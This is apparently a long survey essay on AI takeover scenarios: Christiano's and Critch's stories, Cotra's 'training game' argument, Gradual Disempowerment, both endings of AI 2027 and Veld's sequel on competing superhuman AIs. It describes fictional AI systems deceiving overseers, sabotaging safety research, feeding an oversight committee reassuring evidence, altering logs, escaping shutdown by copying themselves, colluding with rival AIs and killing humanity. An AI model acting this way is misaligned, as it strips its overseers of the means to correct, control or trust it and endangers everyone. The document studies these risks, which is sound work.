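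People find a fix for each problem. If they discover a fraud later, they penalise the AI for it, and future systems learn to avoid anything that people will eventually find out about. People add satellites, auditors, auditors of the auditors, and a hundred cameras to watch each camera. This works for years, and people are healthier and happier by every measure they have. They still have watchdogs, but an AI trained to be suspicious always reports a danger it can't explain, and another AI always reports that there is no danger.

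People trained the machines to keep the cameras from recording anything wrong. In the end the machines achieve this by taking over the sensors and data centres and replacing the training data with data that always shows good news. They stop or kill anyone who would interfere.

A convincing warning would earn an AI a large reward, so it is hard to believe that none would expose the plan. The story therefore needs a plan so complicated that people can't recognise the danger even when an AI explains it step by step. Christiano centres the story on the period of about three years between a slightly strange world and an unrecognisable one. He says the story would be much less frightening if progress were much slower, because people would have time to solve the problem. He also leaves out the enormous amount of alignment work that people and AI systems would be doing by then, although he thinks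 there is a reasonable chance it wouldn't be enough.

### Critch's automated companies

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells a story driven by competition between companies. Software firms sell an assistant that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that use it heavily make deals faster, and the others fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. The companies replace their remaining workers and give them generous payoffs.

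The web sells people excellent goods at very low prices. This protects it from antitrust law, which looks for harm to consumers. Regulators can't follow the companies' transactions, and even the boards of directors can't tell whether the companies still serve people or merely keep them quiet. By the time people understand what is happening, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to daily life for anyone to stop them. The companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can't survive.

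Critch then varies the story so that engineers lose their jobs before managers, or the banks automate themselves instead of being left behind, but the ending is the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues regardless of who carries out each step, and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who leads. If competition drives the production web, shutting down one company or fixing one AI won't stop it.

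The fastest version takes little more than a year. Automated trading organisations do business with almost every large company by day 150, and later they persuade the nuclear powers to disarm, sending armed drones to some of the leaders. They then build factories that each take about six hours to assemble and produce five more factories a day. If none ran out of materials, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days.

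Competition explains why the companies produce as much as they can, but it doesn't explain why the proceeds stop reaching people. The owners would want clean air and food, and an AI that served them would obtain these. On this view the story is about ordinary misaligned AI, and competition is only the setting. A defender can reply that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition weakens it, because boards afraid of falling behind let their AI systems act with fewer and fewer checks. If each generation of systems kept 99 percent of what the owners wanted, only about 37 percent would be left after a hundred generations, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. But the owners would have a strong reason to agree on common limits long before that, so the story depends on their failing to.

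In 2024 Critch gave a 50 percent chance to this kind of ending, in which humanity gradually hands over the Earth to AI and dies out as a result. He thought the handover would most likely come in the 2030s, in which case he expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050.

### Cotra's argument, premise by premise

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cotra, 2022) is the most careful argument of the group. Cotra, who then worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, describes a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex. She concludes that takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold. The first is that companies race to build the most powerful models they can. The second is that rewarding models for doing well at many different tasks, judged largely by human evaluators, keeps working until the models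 can do scientific research on their own. The third is that companies work hard on everyday safety but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover.

Cotra assumes the race and the weak precautions for the sake of argument, to see what better precautions would have to prevent. She also expected progress to be slower in reality, with many models learning on the job over years. It is still unclear whether precautions will be as weak as she assumes. When Robert Wiblin interviewed Cotra in October 2025, AI companies said they planned to use their AI systems for safety work at the critical time, but none had said what share of their AI labour would go to it.

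**Broad training produces a general planner.** Alex works at an ordinary computer, taking in images of the screen and producing keystrokes. It learns first to predict text and video, then to imitate people at work, and then to earn rewards in mathematics, games, programming and business advice. With so many tasks, it does better by learning how the world works than by memorising answers. Magma wants inventive long-term plans and rewards them, so its method would almost certainly produce a planner. Cotra accepts, though, that a team of narrow systems might do the same research without any of them being able to plan broadly.

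**Alex understands how its training works.** Cotra compares Alex to a literature student who knows how a professor's politics affect grading. Magma could try to hide Alex's situation from it, but Alex constantly deals with human evaluators, and Magma wants it to do AI research, which requires knowing how people train models like Alex. Removing all the clues would make Alex much less commercially valuable. Of the four premises, this is the hardest to dispute if one accepts that Alex is a capable scientist.

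**Training rewards what looks good.** If an evaluator holds a false belief, Alex gets more reward by agreeing than by telling the truth. Cotra gives the example of the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s and asking how the planets move. The strategy that earns the most reward is to appear honest and safe while deceiving people wherever this increases reward, which she calls playing the training game. Cotra argues that if Magma hired wiser evaluators, or set traps and penalised Alex for cheating, Alex's everyday behaviour would be much better, but Alex would also learn to judge when it might be caught. Honesty would earn as much reward as the training game only if deception never increased reward.

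This reasoning shows which strategy earns the most reward, but training may not find that strategy. Suppose deception earns more reward than honesty in one task out of ten thousand. A perfect search for reward would still find deception, but a real training process might settle on honesty with an occasional lapse. Some researchers told Cotra that honesty might be a simpler strategy for a network to learn. She found their arguments unconvincing and thought it dangerous to rely on training being imperfect in the way people would like. That is a good reason for caution, though it doesn't make deception the likely result. Researchers tested the question directly in 2025 and 2026.

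**Alex takes over when humans can no longer control it.** Magma releases perhaps hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to do research, and their discoveries pay for more and better copies. The world soon changes too fast for Magma's staff to follow, so they can reward Alex only for crude results, such as rising profits. Eventually Alex can get more reward by seizing the computers that record its rewards, or the people who decide them, than by doing what the staff ask.

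Alex learns to maximise reward within a single training episode, so if it cares only about reward, it might have no reason to attempt a takeover, which could last longer than that. But Magma retroactively changes the reward when it finds old misconduct, which gives Alex a reason to care about what people discover later. If Alex has other goals instead, Cotra thinks it would probably pursue them better without human control. She also considers that Alex might truly want to help people. It would still have had to play the training game to keep its scores up, so people couldn't tell from its good behaviour whether it had that goal or one of many others.

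Others hope that Alex would have moral scruples, as most people do. Cotra answers that people under the absolute control of a group that didn't share their values could rebel without being psychopaths. If Alex tried to rebel too early and Magma caught it, Magma's punishment could teach it to wait. A clean record would then be weak evidence that Alex was safe, as in the stories of a single hidden system.

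### Disempowerment without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a takeover in which no AI plots against people. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these systems can't run without human work. Wages make up about 60 percent of the American economy, and consumers account for about 70 percent of its spending. If AI does the work, money no longer flows mainly to workers, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

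Governments face a similar change. A state funded by oil can ignore its citizens more easily because it depends less on their taxes, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies would be in the same position. Automated police and armies would also remove an old limit on rulers, since human soldiers can refuse to fire. In culture, harmful ideas have tended to die out when they ruined the communities that held them, but AI systems could keep such ideas going without any human community.

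One of these systems could be used to repair another. For instance, the state could tax AI and share out the income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but lose their say in what happens. In the worse one, AI companies outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from lost jobs to unaffordable basic needs, and concludes that much of the remedy must come after the AI exists, in how society uses it and provides for people.

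Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario shows a society sliding into disaster without real opposition. In his view, it includes feedback that makes things worse but leaves out feedback that slows the decline, such as protest, political movements and changes in what people think AI is for. He expects the anticipation of powerful AI to cause upheaval before the AI itself does. Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, but argue that any country or company that holds back loses out to competitors, and that firms growing rich from AI will use their money to influence politics and opinion. Their argument explains why resistance might fail, but doesn't show that it would fail everywhere. People who are losing their incomes while they still have votes and armies would have a motive and the means to act.

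### Blame, warning and the last chance to stop

In Cotra's story, the blame lies with a company that took too few precautions and an AI that knowingly deceived it. In Christiano's 2021 story, takeover results from people continuing to reward good news after they can no longer check it, without any deliberate betrayal. Critch describes his own ending in two ways that he considers compatible. In one, many agents each did part of the damage, and in the other, competitive pressure caused the damage through whichever agents were available. The first description suggests giving every AI a strong aversion to harming humanity, and the second suggests reducing the competitive pressure. Kulveit and colleagues argue that better-behaved AI isn't enough, because each system could do exactly what its user asked while people as a whole lost their influence.

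The decline is easiest to see in *Gradual Disempowerment*, at least for anyone who looks beyond economic growth. The paper suggests tracking the share of national income that goes to AI, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and how hard new laws are for people to understand. Critch's characters all eventually learn the truth, but too late to act on it. In Christiano's 2019 essay, experts are still arguing about whether things are going well while humans lose control, and they may never agree that control has been lost. In Cotra's scenario, the company Magma might see a few warning signs and then be reassured when they stop.

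Cotra's takeover is easiest to stop before Magma releases Alex, while the company can still switch it off, although a rival might then release something similar. In Christiano's 2021 story, people could shut down the new factories well into the boom, but a country that did so alone would give up its military power. In one of Critch's versions, by the time governments want to act, they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still change course, but they know of no concrete plan that would work. They see limits on AI's role as stopgaps, because the more profit a limit costs, the harder companies and countries will try to get around it.

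## AI 2027 and its two endings

The two endings of *AI 2027* diverge at a committee vote in October 2027. By then the leading American AI company depends on a system that its safety researchers suspect of working against them, and the committee has to decide whether to keep using it. The system hides its aims, as Sable does, but it comes out of ordinary commercial training, like Alex in Cotra's argument. It stays in its data centre because it can get more there than it could by escaping.

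### From unreliable agents to automated research

The AI Futures Project calls the leading company OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and places its rivals three to nine months behind. In 2025 OpenBrain's AI agents are impressive but unreliable. The company focuses on making them good at AI research, because automating its research would let it improve its next model sooner. It hopes this will help it beat its American competitors and DeepCent, China's leading company. By the end of the year it is building data centres that could train a model with 10²⁸ operations, about 500 times as many as were used to train GPT-4.

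In early 2026, a model named Agent-1 lets OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50 percent faster than it could without AI. This figure excludes growth in computing power, which accounts for about half of AI progress and continues at its usual rate. If algorithms improved ten times faster, overall progress would therefore be only about five times faster.

China's leader has long distrusted software companies, but in mid-2026 he starts merging the country's AI research into one effort under DeepCent. American export controls have left China with about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, so it gathers most of its new chips at a single site beside a nuclear power station. Its intelligence services also plan to steal OpenBrain's weights. They think they may be able to do this only once, so they have to choose which model to steal.

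In AI 2027, OpenBrain trains Agent-2 almost continuously from January 2027, and the model triples the pace of algorithmic progress. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped, but finds no evidence that it wants to. OpenBrain keeps the model from the public, partly because of the danger and partly to use it for research. In February the company shows Agent-2 to government officials, who are most interested in its hacking ability. Advisers persuade the President not to nationalise OpenBrain. Soon afterwards, Chinese agents with inside help copy Agent-2's weights in under two hours. The President retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

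Two discoveries in March lead to Agent-3. The first lets the model think in long lists of numbers, as Sable does. Such a list might carry a thousand times as much information as a word, but people can't read it. The second is a training cycle. A model uses a lot of computing power to reach better answers than it normally would, for instance by making many attempts and keeping the best. OpenBrain then trains a new model to reach the same answers quickly, and repeats the process with that model.

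Agent-3 is a superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which amount to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed. That is as much labour as 1.5 million top programmers could supply, yet it makes algorithmic progress only four times faster. Somebody still has to choose good experiments, which Agent-3 does less well than it programs, and extra programmers add less and less. The speed-up then grows as OpenBrain trains its models to do more of the research:

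| Date | System | Speed-up in algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, 200,000 copies | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, 250,000 copies | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, 300,000 copies | 50 |

Each copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human and thinks about 50 times as fast, so it does about a year's thinking every week. A shortage of chips for experiments limits how much the copies speed up research. The later figures come from the group's takeoff forecast, and the authors call them highly uncertain.

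Few people outside OpenBrain know how far it has got. The company had promised to show Britain its models before deployment, but it takes "deployment" to mean only release outside the company, so it tells Britain nothing. New security rules push out some employees, including AI safety sympathisers who might talk to outsiders. In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper model that is still better than its typical employee. Even so, 60 percent of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25 percent approve.

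By August the White House is more afraid of losing to China than of the AI. It draws up plans to seize rival companies' computers and to attack Chinese data centres, while a much smaller group of officials considers what to do if an AI goes rogue. DeepCent is two months behind. China has 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, compared with 70 percent for all American companies combined, so it has good reason to want an arms control treaty. Its diplomats raise the idea without success.

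### How Agent-4 turns against its makers

OpenBrain wants its models to follow the Spec, a written set of goals and rules. In an appendix, the AI Futures Project gives one hypothesis about why the models don't, but stresses that researchers disagree about what goals such systems would have.

A model that has only learned to predict text is harmless. It can imitate almost any author and has no settled character. OpenBrain then successfully trains it to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Problems begin when OpenBrain next trains the model on long, difficult tasks and rewards success. Strict honesty sometimes lowers its score, so the model stops counting convenient phrasing as lying, or comes to think that helping can justify a lie. It also learns that information, resources and people's good opinion are useful for almost any task. At first it seeks them in order to be a better assistant.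 But repeating that reasoning each time takes effort, so training gradually removes it, and the model ends up wanting these things for their own sake.

Some of the training rewards honesty, but OpenBrain can check for honesty only in narrow areas such as well-defined machine learning problems. Agent-3 fabricates results less often as its training continues, but the staff can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

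In AI 2027, Agent-3 is misaligned but isn't plotting against its overseers. It tries to look good to them and seldom thinks about its long-term goals. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and goes through far more training, mostly in simulated companies staffed by its own copies. Agent-3 helps grade Agent-4 but understands its thinking no better than humans understand Agent-3's, and Agent-4 soon knows exactly how to impress Agent-3. Agent-4 ends up wanting to solve problems, advance AI research, and gain knowledge and power. It sees the Spec as an annoying constraint, much as a profit-minded chief executive sees regulation. Individual copies are routinely shut down during the work and don't mind, but the copies as a group try to preserve themselves and gain influence, much as human organisations do.

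Under this hypothesis, Agent-4 has practically no concern for what humans want. This claim is much stronger than the claim that its honesty has eroded, and the account of training supports it less. A model that learned human values from its training text might distort some of them and keep others. AI 2027 calls it quite plausible that Agent-4 would care about people to some extent. It also says the story would be importantly different, and more hopeful, if the first AI systems to automate research still did most of their thinking in honest English, since people could then spot misalignment much more easily.

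Agent-4 doesn't try to escape because people would probably notice eventually, whereas an AI that keeps their trust will get to design its successor. OpenBrain wants this successor, Agent-5, to follow the Spec, but Agent-4 plans to make it loyal to Agent-4 instead. Meanwhile, Agent-4 does most of its work as instructed but deliberately underperforms on the small part of safety research that might expose it.

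Agent-3 then finds that adding random noise to Agent-4's network improves its results on some safety tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to do them badly. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. None of this is proof, because the probes give false alarms. Experiments with deliberately misaligned models show that OpenBrain's methods would miss a scheming model, but not that Agent-4 is scheming. AI 2027 calls it very plausible that a real company wouldn't catch such scheming.

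### The leak and the vote

The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a system that people can understand, even if it is less capable. The executives are interested but hesitate. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House worries about both the AI and a private company having so much power. It considers replacing the company's chief executive but backs down when employees protest, and sets up an Oversight Committee of company managers and government representatives instead.

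The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that the company is making years of progress in weeks, that the whole project depends on a system that may be misaligned, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious risk of takeover. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. They say a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably by military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. They consider both options extreme and unlikely. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes extra safety training and better monitoring, which would let the work continue at almost full speed.

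With research running 50 times faster than normal, two months contain about eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress, which is why the executives dread a pause and the safety team dreads continuing without one. The demand for better evidence is not entirely neutral, because Agent-4 already runs the company's cybersecurity and much of its daily work, so the longer the committee waits for proof, the more of the evidence will pass through the system under suspicion.

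The committee votes 6 to 4 in both endings. The majority favours continuing in the race ending and slowing down in the slowdown ending, so the two futures diverge only because two members vote differently.

### The race ending

OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes and the warning signs go away, but only because Agent-4 has become more careful. Agent-4 now faces the same problem its makers had, how to give an AI the right goals. Its own drives conflict, and it can't easily tell which of them it endorses. It therefore gives Agent-5 one goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4, and puts off deciding on any others.

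In November, Agent-4 understands its own network well enough to rewrite much of it as long but orderly computer code, creating Agent-5. AI 2027 predicts that such a redesign would make an AI much more capable. Ordinary training improves a network through small adjustments and can get stuck with a mediocre design, while a designer who understands the whole network can rebuild it.

The company uses its older models to monitor Agent-5, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 can't keep up with it, and Agent-4 is on its side. Agent-5 learns from the company's internal messages what would alarm the Oversight Committee and what would reassure it, and arranges for the committee to see only reassuring evidence. The committee is easy to persuade because it has already decided that things are probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and Agent-5 offers profitable products and a decisive victory over China.

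DeepCent is now three months behind. Chinese safety experts have frightened their country's leader by arguing that the AI systems are misaligned, and he offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. Most Americans want their government to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees with them. This refusal matters as much as the vote, because the case against slowing down in October rested partly on the claim that a treaty was unlikely, and nobody in charge reconsiders when China offers one in November.

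In AI 2027, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of controlling their future. By then, the most powerful people in Washington spend hours a day talking to Agent-5, which gives better advice and is better company than any human. It could perhaps stage a coup already, but people could probably still switch it off, so it prefers to gain influence by advising, lobbying and trading favours. The AI Futures Project deliberately avoids claiming that a superintelligence could persuade anyone of anything. It argues that this part of the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

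In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public. The economy booms, governments are generous to people who lose their jobs, and those who predicted disaster look foolish. Only China's AI, DeepCent-2, understands what is happening, because it would do the same in Agent-5's position. The two systems have somewhat different goals but agree to support each other against humans. Each convinces its country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both governments give AI more control of their forces and open special economic zones, where AI plans the factories and few regulations apply.

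By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. To show that this might be possible, AI 2027 points to the Second World War, when the United States converted car factories to make planes and tanks. It imagines a similar conversion happening about five times faster because superintelligences manage it. It also calculates that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, so a fully robotic economy might double in size at least that fast if it had enough raw materials. The comparison is rough, since a car factory buys its parts from thousands of suppliers and makes none of its own machines.

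In 2029 the two countries agree to end their arms race. Each will replace its AI with a new one, Consensus-1, which the two superintelligences design together and which will supposedly want both nations to flourish. It actually serves its designers, and it has no rival. Consensus-1 cures most diseases and ends poverty. It can safely wait because its position gets stronger every month, and people take each week without trouble as further evidence that they can trust it.

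In mid-2030 the AI kills almost all humans with biological weapons because they are in the way of its expansion. It keeps scans of their brains. By 2035 laboratories and data centres have spread over the Earth. Some contain human-like creatures the AI has bred to look at research results all day and approve of them, which satisfies one of Agent-4's old drives.

Consensus-1 is in control before the killings, since by 2029 everyone knows that humans would lose a fight and hardly any institution could organise one. If it had cared a little about people, they might have gone on living in comfort, but this would have been just as much a takeover because they would still have had no say in what happened.

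### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, public pressure and their own fears lead a majority of the committee to support slowing down. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the memory its copies share, so they have to send one another messages in English. The copies have told many lies and can no longer easily coordinate to maintain them. Weaker models read all the messages, and the safety team uses the lies it finds to train a lie detector.

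OpenBrain has only about ten people with real experience of aligning superhuman AI, so it brings in several dozen more from outside, which also makes shared blind spots less likely. The researchers take copies of Agent-4 saved in earlier weeks, isolate them, and question each one about its research. All the copies claim the work is too complicated for humans, but their answers contradict one another when the researchers press for details. Agent-4 has largely worked out how to understand the inside of a neural network and has hidden its discoveries to use them on its successor. This is enough for OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4 and bring back Agent-3.

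The next model, Safer-1, has to think in English. OpenBrain avoids rewarding thoughts for looking nice, because that would teach the model to disguise them. Safer-1 speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, because its training is mostly unchanged, but people can read its plans and see what has gone wrong. They try many changes to the training and read the model's thoughts to check the effect of each. By January 2028 this has produced Safer-2, which really has the goals in the Spec. Safer-2 can then check a more powerful model whose thoughts people can't follow, and that model can check the next. This process reaches superintelligence in April with Safer-4.

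OpenBrain thus takes about three months to solve a problem that its researchers had barely started on. AI systems do most of the thinking and all of the programming. According to a footnote, OpenBrain gets Agent-4 to help train Safer-1 because unaided humans can't keep up. Most of the evidence that Safer-4 is safe also comes from AI systems. The safety team knows that it may not discover any earlier mistake until too late. Some members beg for more time, but DeepCent is close behind.

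The slowdown is shrinking OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent. To protect that lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to close the competing projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders cooperate because they get positions in the merged project. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's share, but by December DeepCent's AI is about as capable as OpenBrain's. The Oversight Committee, which now has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President, must approve any change to the Spec.

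A few of these people think about taking over the world, which they could do by having the AI systems secretly trained to obey them while appearing to serve everyone. Some are held back by scruples, and others by fear that their allies or the AI would betray them. A secret loyalty is also much harder to hide when the AI's thoughts are readable, so the technique that exposes a misaligned AI gives some protection against human plotters. As another safeguard, the committee lets every member see the others' conversations with the AI.

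The slowdown ending soon returns to racing. In February 2028, Safer-3 gives the President three options: hold back and let China win, race ahead, or make a deal. He chooses to race, and both countries build robot factories and weapons. DeepCent, afraid of falling behind, has settled for a quick alignment method that doesn't work. Safer-4 suspects that China's newest model, DeepCent-2, is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats offer tests to prove it. The Chinese run the tests on their own computers, where DeepCent-2 may control security, and the tests find nothing wrong.

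In July DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China. It tells Safer-4 that it cares only about computing power and certain kinds of research. Since Safer-4 and America are stronger, Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and can do almost whatever it wants on Earth, while DeepCent-2 gets the rest. Neither trusts the other to keep the bargain, so they design a new AI, again named Consensus-1, whose first duty is to enforce the bargain, and chips that can run nothing else. Once most of the chips in both countries run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to break the agreement would first have to defeat its own computers. China's leaders believe they are signing an ordinary peace treaty, while Safer-4 tells the White House the truth.

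Both endings depend on a treaty that AI systems negotiate and people can't properly check. The systems deceive both the US and Chinese governments in the race ending, but only China's in the slowdown ending. The slowdown ending, the happier of the two, depends on Safer-4 being honest, which the White House can't verify for itself.

Safer-4 gives both candidates roughly equal help in the November 2028 election, and the Vice President wins. The following years bring fusion power, cures for many diseases and a basic income, along with enormous inequality. Around 2030, protests in China turn into a bloodless coup, which the superintelligences have planned for years and support with drones. Democratic elections follow. Countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is clearly under American control, and people begin to settle the solar system.

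This ending leaves open who will rule. The Oversight Committee has let democracy continue, but the AI Futures Project thinks this can't last, because people will eventually realise how much power the committee has and demand it back. If its members are divided, some may alert Congress or the press. The AI systems then won't all serve one side, and power could pass to Congress and eventually to the public. If ambitious members prevail, they could keep power indefinitely, perhaps while holding elections whose results they control. By 2030 the members probably know which outcome to expect, even if nobody else does.

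Later summaries are darker than the 2025 text. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander says the likely outcomes are "oligarchy or extinction". 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* likewise describes the alternative to extinction as an irreversible concentration of power. The 2025 text treats such a concentration of power as one of two plausible results of the slowdown.

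### What the authors disclaim

The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending as the outcome that seemed most plausible, and the slowdown ending as the most likely way for humans to stay in control after the same crisis. Having two endings therefore doesn't imply that they are equally likely. The project says that the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions and requires luck, as well as "virtuous people winning power struggles".

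AI 2027 doesn't recommend the slowdown ending, but it says many people, most notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like it. It adds that most of the companies are arguably aiming for something closer to the race ending and expect it to go well because they think their AI won't be misaligned. It asks the companies to write down what success would look like, even if only in a ten-page scenario.

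For events from October 2027 onwards, AI 2027 guesses what systems more capable than its authors would do, and compares this to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Yudkowsky and Soares use nearly the same comparison as a reason to predict only the ending. The AI Futures Project wrote out the steps anyway, because it thought the project would lose much of its value if it only claimed in the abstract that the AI would find some way to win. In his introduction, which Manuel reposted on the EA Forum, Kokotajlo hopes only that the story will "rhyme with reality" enough to help people prepare.

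The group's actual recommendation, *AI 2040*, diverges from the story before any such vote. As Astral Codex Ten describes the plan, the American and Chinese governments reach an agreement before superintelligence exists, and inspectors can account for about 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. The two countries then hold AI at about the level of the best humans for several years. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, America slows down alone for a few months and has a superintelligence by the following April.

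## Other stories of takeover within a few years

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 does nothing to stop OpenBrain when it decides to shut Agent-4 down. Kokotajlo now admits that this is a flaw, because such a capable system would probably find some way to resist. Steven Veld explores how it might do so in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which the AI Futures Project published on its blog in January 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped decide how the plot develops.

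Veld also gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. Veld keeps the dates from *AI 2027* so that readers can see what difference resistance and competition make. But Veld also makes alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent, and the AI systems more persuasive, so the effect of resistance and competition is a little harder to isolate.

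### Four companies and an AI that resists

In early 2027, OpenBrain and NeuroMorph let their models think in lists of numbers that people can't read. Elaris tries this too, finds that it makes cheating harder to catch, and keeps its model thinking in text for now. DeepCent, more than six months behind, steals Agent-2 and turns it into a model called Deep-1.

The American companies need money to keep up with one another, so they release powerful models early. A hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model, Neuro-2, to update its medication-dispensing software. Neuro-2 makes the software faster by removing a safety check that rarely matters, and four patients in intensive care die. The company's records show that the model had identified the risk of an overdose and not reported it. Protests follow, and Congress approves $1.5 billion for safety research. NeuroMorph raises safety's share of its computing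 power from 4 to 9 percent, while OpenBrain stays at 3 percent. Elaris uses NeuroMorph's research to train Elara-3, which thinks in numbers but turns out to be mostly aligned.

The deaths matter to the plot because they prepare the public and the government to take the later warning about Agent-4 seriously. One reader of the blog thought people would forget four deaths within days and guessed that it would take about ten thousand to change anything.

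Agent-4 appears in September and expects OpenBrain to discover that it is misaligned. If it escaped, it would have few computers, no allies, and no excuse if people caught it. Instead, it uses its large role in OpenBrain's security to let the next Chinese theft succeed. At DeepCent, Deep-1 already handles security and chooses the experiments. Deep-1 is also misaligned, and the two systems secretly combine their work so closely that each depends on the other.

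In October a whistleblower exposes the concerns about Agent-4, and NeuroMorph merges into Elaris. The President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. In a week they carry out hundreds of tests that human researchers would have needed months to devise. Elara-3 correctly becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is working against people. But Agent-4 has altered its own logs and draws attention to everything suspicious in Elara-3's record, so the human experts find the results ambiguous. The White House shuts Agent-4 down anyway because it is more likely than not misaligned. DeepCent freezes its copies too, but Agent-4 has already smuggled itself onto computers around the world.

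In November, Agent-4 gets its weights posted all over the internet and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, telling them that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. America threatens sanctions against any country that uses Agent-4 and offers a share of its own AI computing power to countries that accept inspections. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and begin using Agent-4. Agent-4 secretly helps criminals, which makes governments more eager for its help against crime. As the danger of war grows, many of them let it control drones and missiles.

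### Dividing the universe

By this time DeepCent has renamed its improved model Deep-2. Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over at only 10 percent and expect it to fall, because America has much more computing power and Elara-3 will soon overtake them. In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre, and Russia and China warn that they might use nuclear weapons if America doesn't stop developing AI. On Elara-3's advice, America destroys much of Iran's drone force but takes no further action.

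Without a world war to exploit, the two misaligned systems offer Elara-3 a deal. Humans would keep the Earth and a quarter of space, Agent-4 would get another quarter, and Deep-2 would get half. Elara-3 reports the offer to the White House, which accepts.

These terms are surprisingly good for the weaker side. Suppose the 10 percent estimate is right, the loser of a war gets nothing, and the two misaligned systems care only about how much of space they can expect to control. They should then accept any share above 10 percent. Humans would have a 90 percent chance of keeping everything if they fought, so a guaranteed quarter is better for them only if it is worth more than 90 percent as much as the whole. Perhaps it is, since people may have little use for distant galaxies, and even a war they won would kill many of them. Veld explains the split in much this way, but a tougher negotiator might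 have kept far more for humans.

Each side also needs a reason to believe that the other will keep its word. In October, Agent-4 and Deep-1 can cooperate because neither could seize power alone. By December that isn't enough, since Elara-3 might become superintelligent and destroy the others. At first the countries shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power, which throws the economy into disarray. During 2028 they replace the shutdown with an enforcement AI that the three systems have designed together. It is called Consensus-1 and resembles the AI of the same name in *AI 2027*. Most governments think they have signed an arms control treaty and don't know about the division of space. America and its allies later use Elara-3 to overthrow the Chinese government, which Deep-2 has betrayed.

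In this story, competition between companies speeds up the race, but it also exposes the public to powerful AI sooner and makes it more likely that at least one company succeeds at alignment. If each of three companies had an independent 30 percent chance of succeeding at alignment, there would be about a 66 percent chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.7³), but about a 97 percent chance that at least one fails (1 − 0.3³). Companies that copy one another's methods would also tend to succeed or fail together.

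So a world with many companies may well contain both aligned and misaligned systems, and much depends on which kind has the advantage. Veld argues that an aligned system can win human support and doesn't need to lie about itself. A misaligned one can break laws, hurt people and act without permission, which helps it most in fields where attack is easier than defence. Veld is unsure of the overall effect, and is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project.

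Veld thought the deal could plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and wrote the peaceful ending partly because it was easier to work out. Kokotajlo found the sequence of upheaval and treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, but took it seriously because similar events often happen in the group's tabletop exercises.

### A million escaped copies

Agent-4 is the first AI to escape in Veld's story. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, another branch of *AI 2027*, much weaker systems get loose more than a year earlier. In mid-2026 a developer openly releases a model that can copy itself across rented computers. Some people run it carelessly, and others send it out deliberately, often with money to get started.

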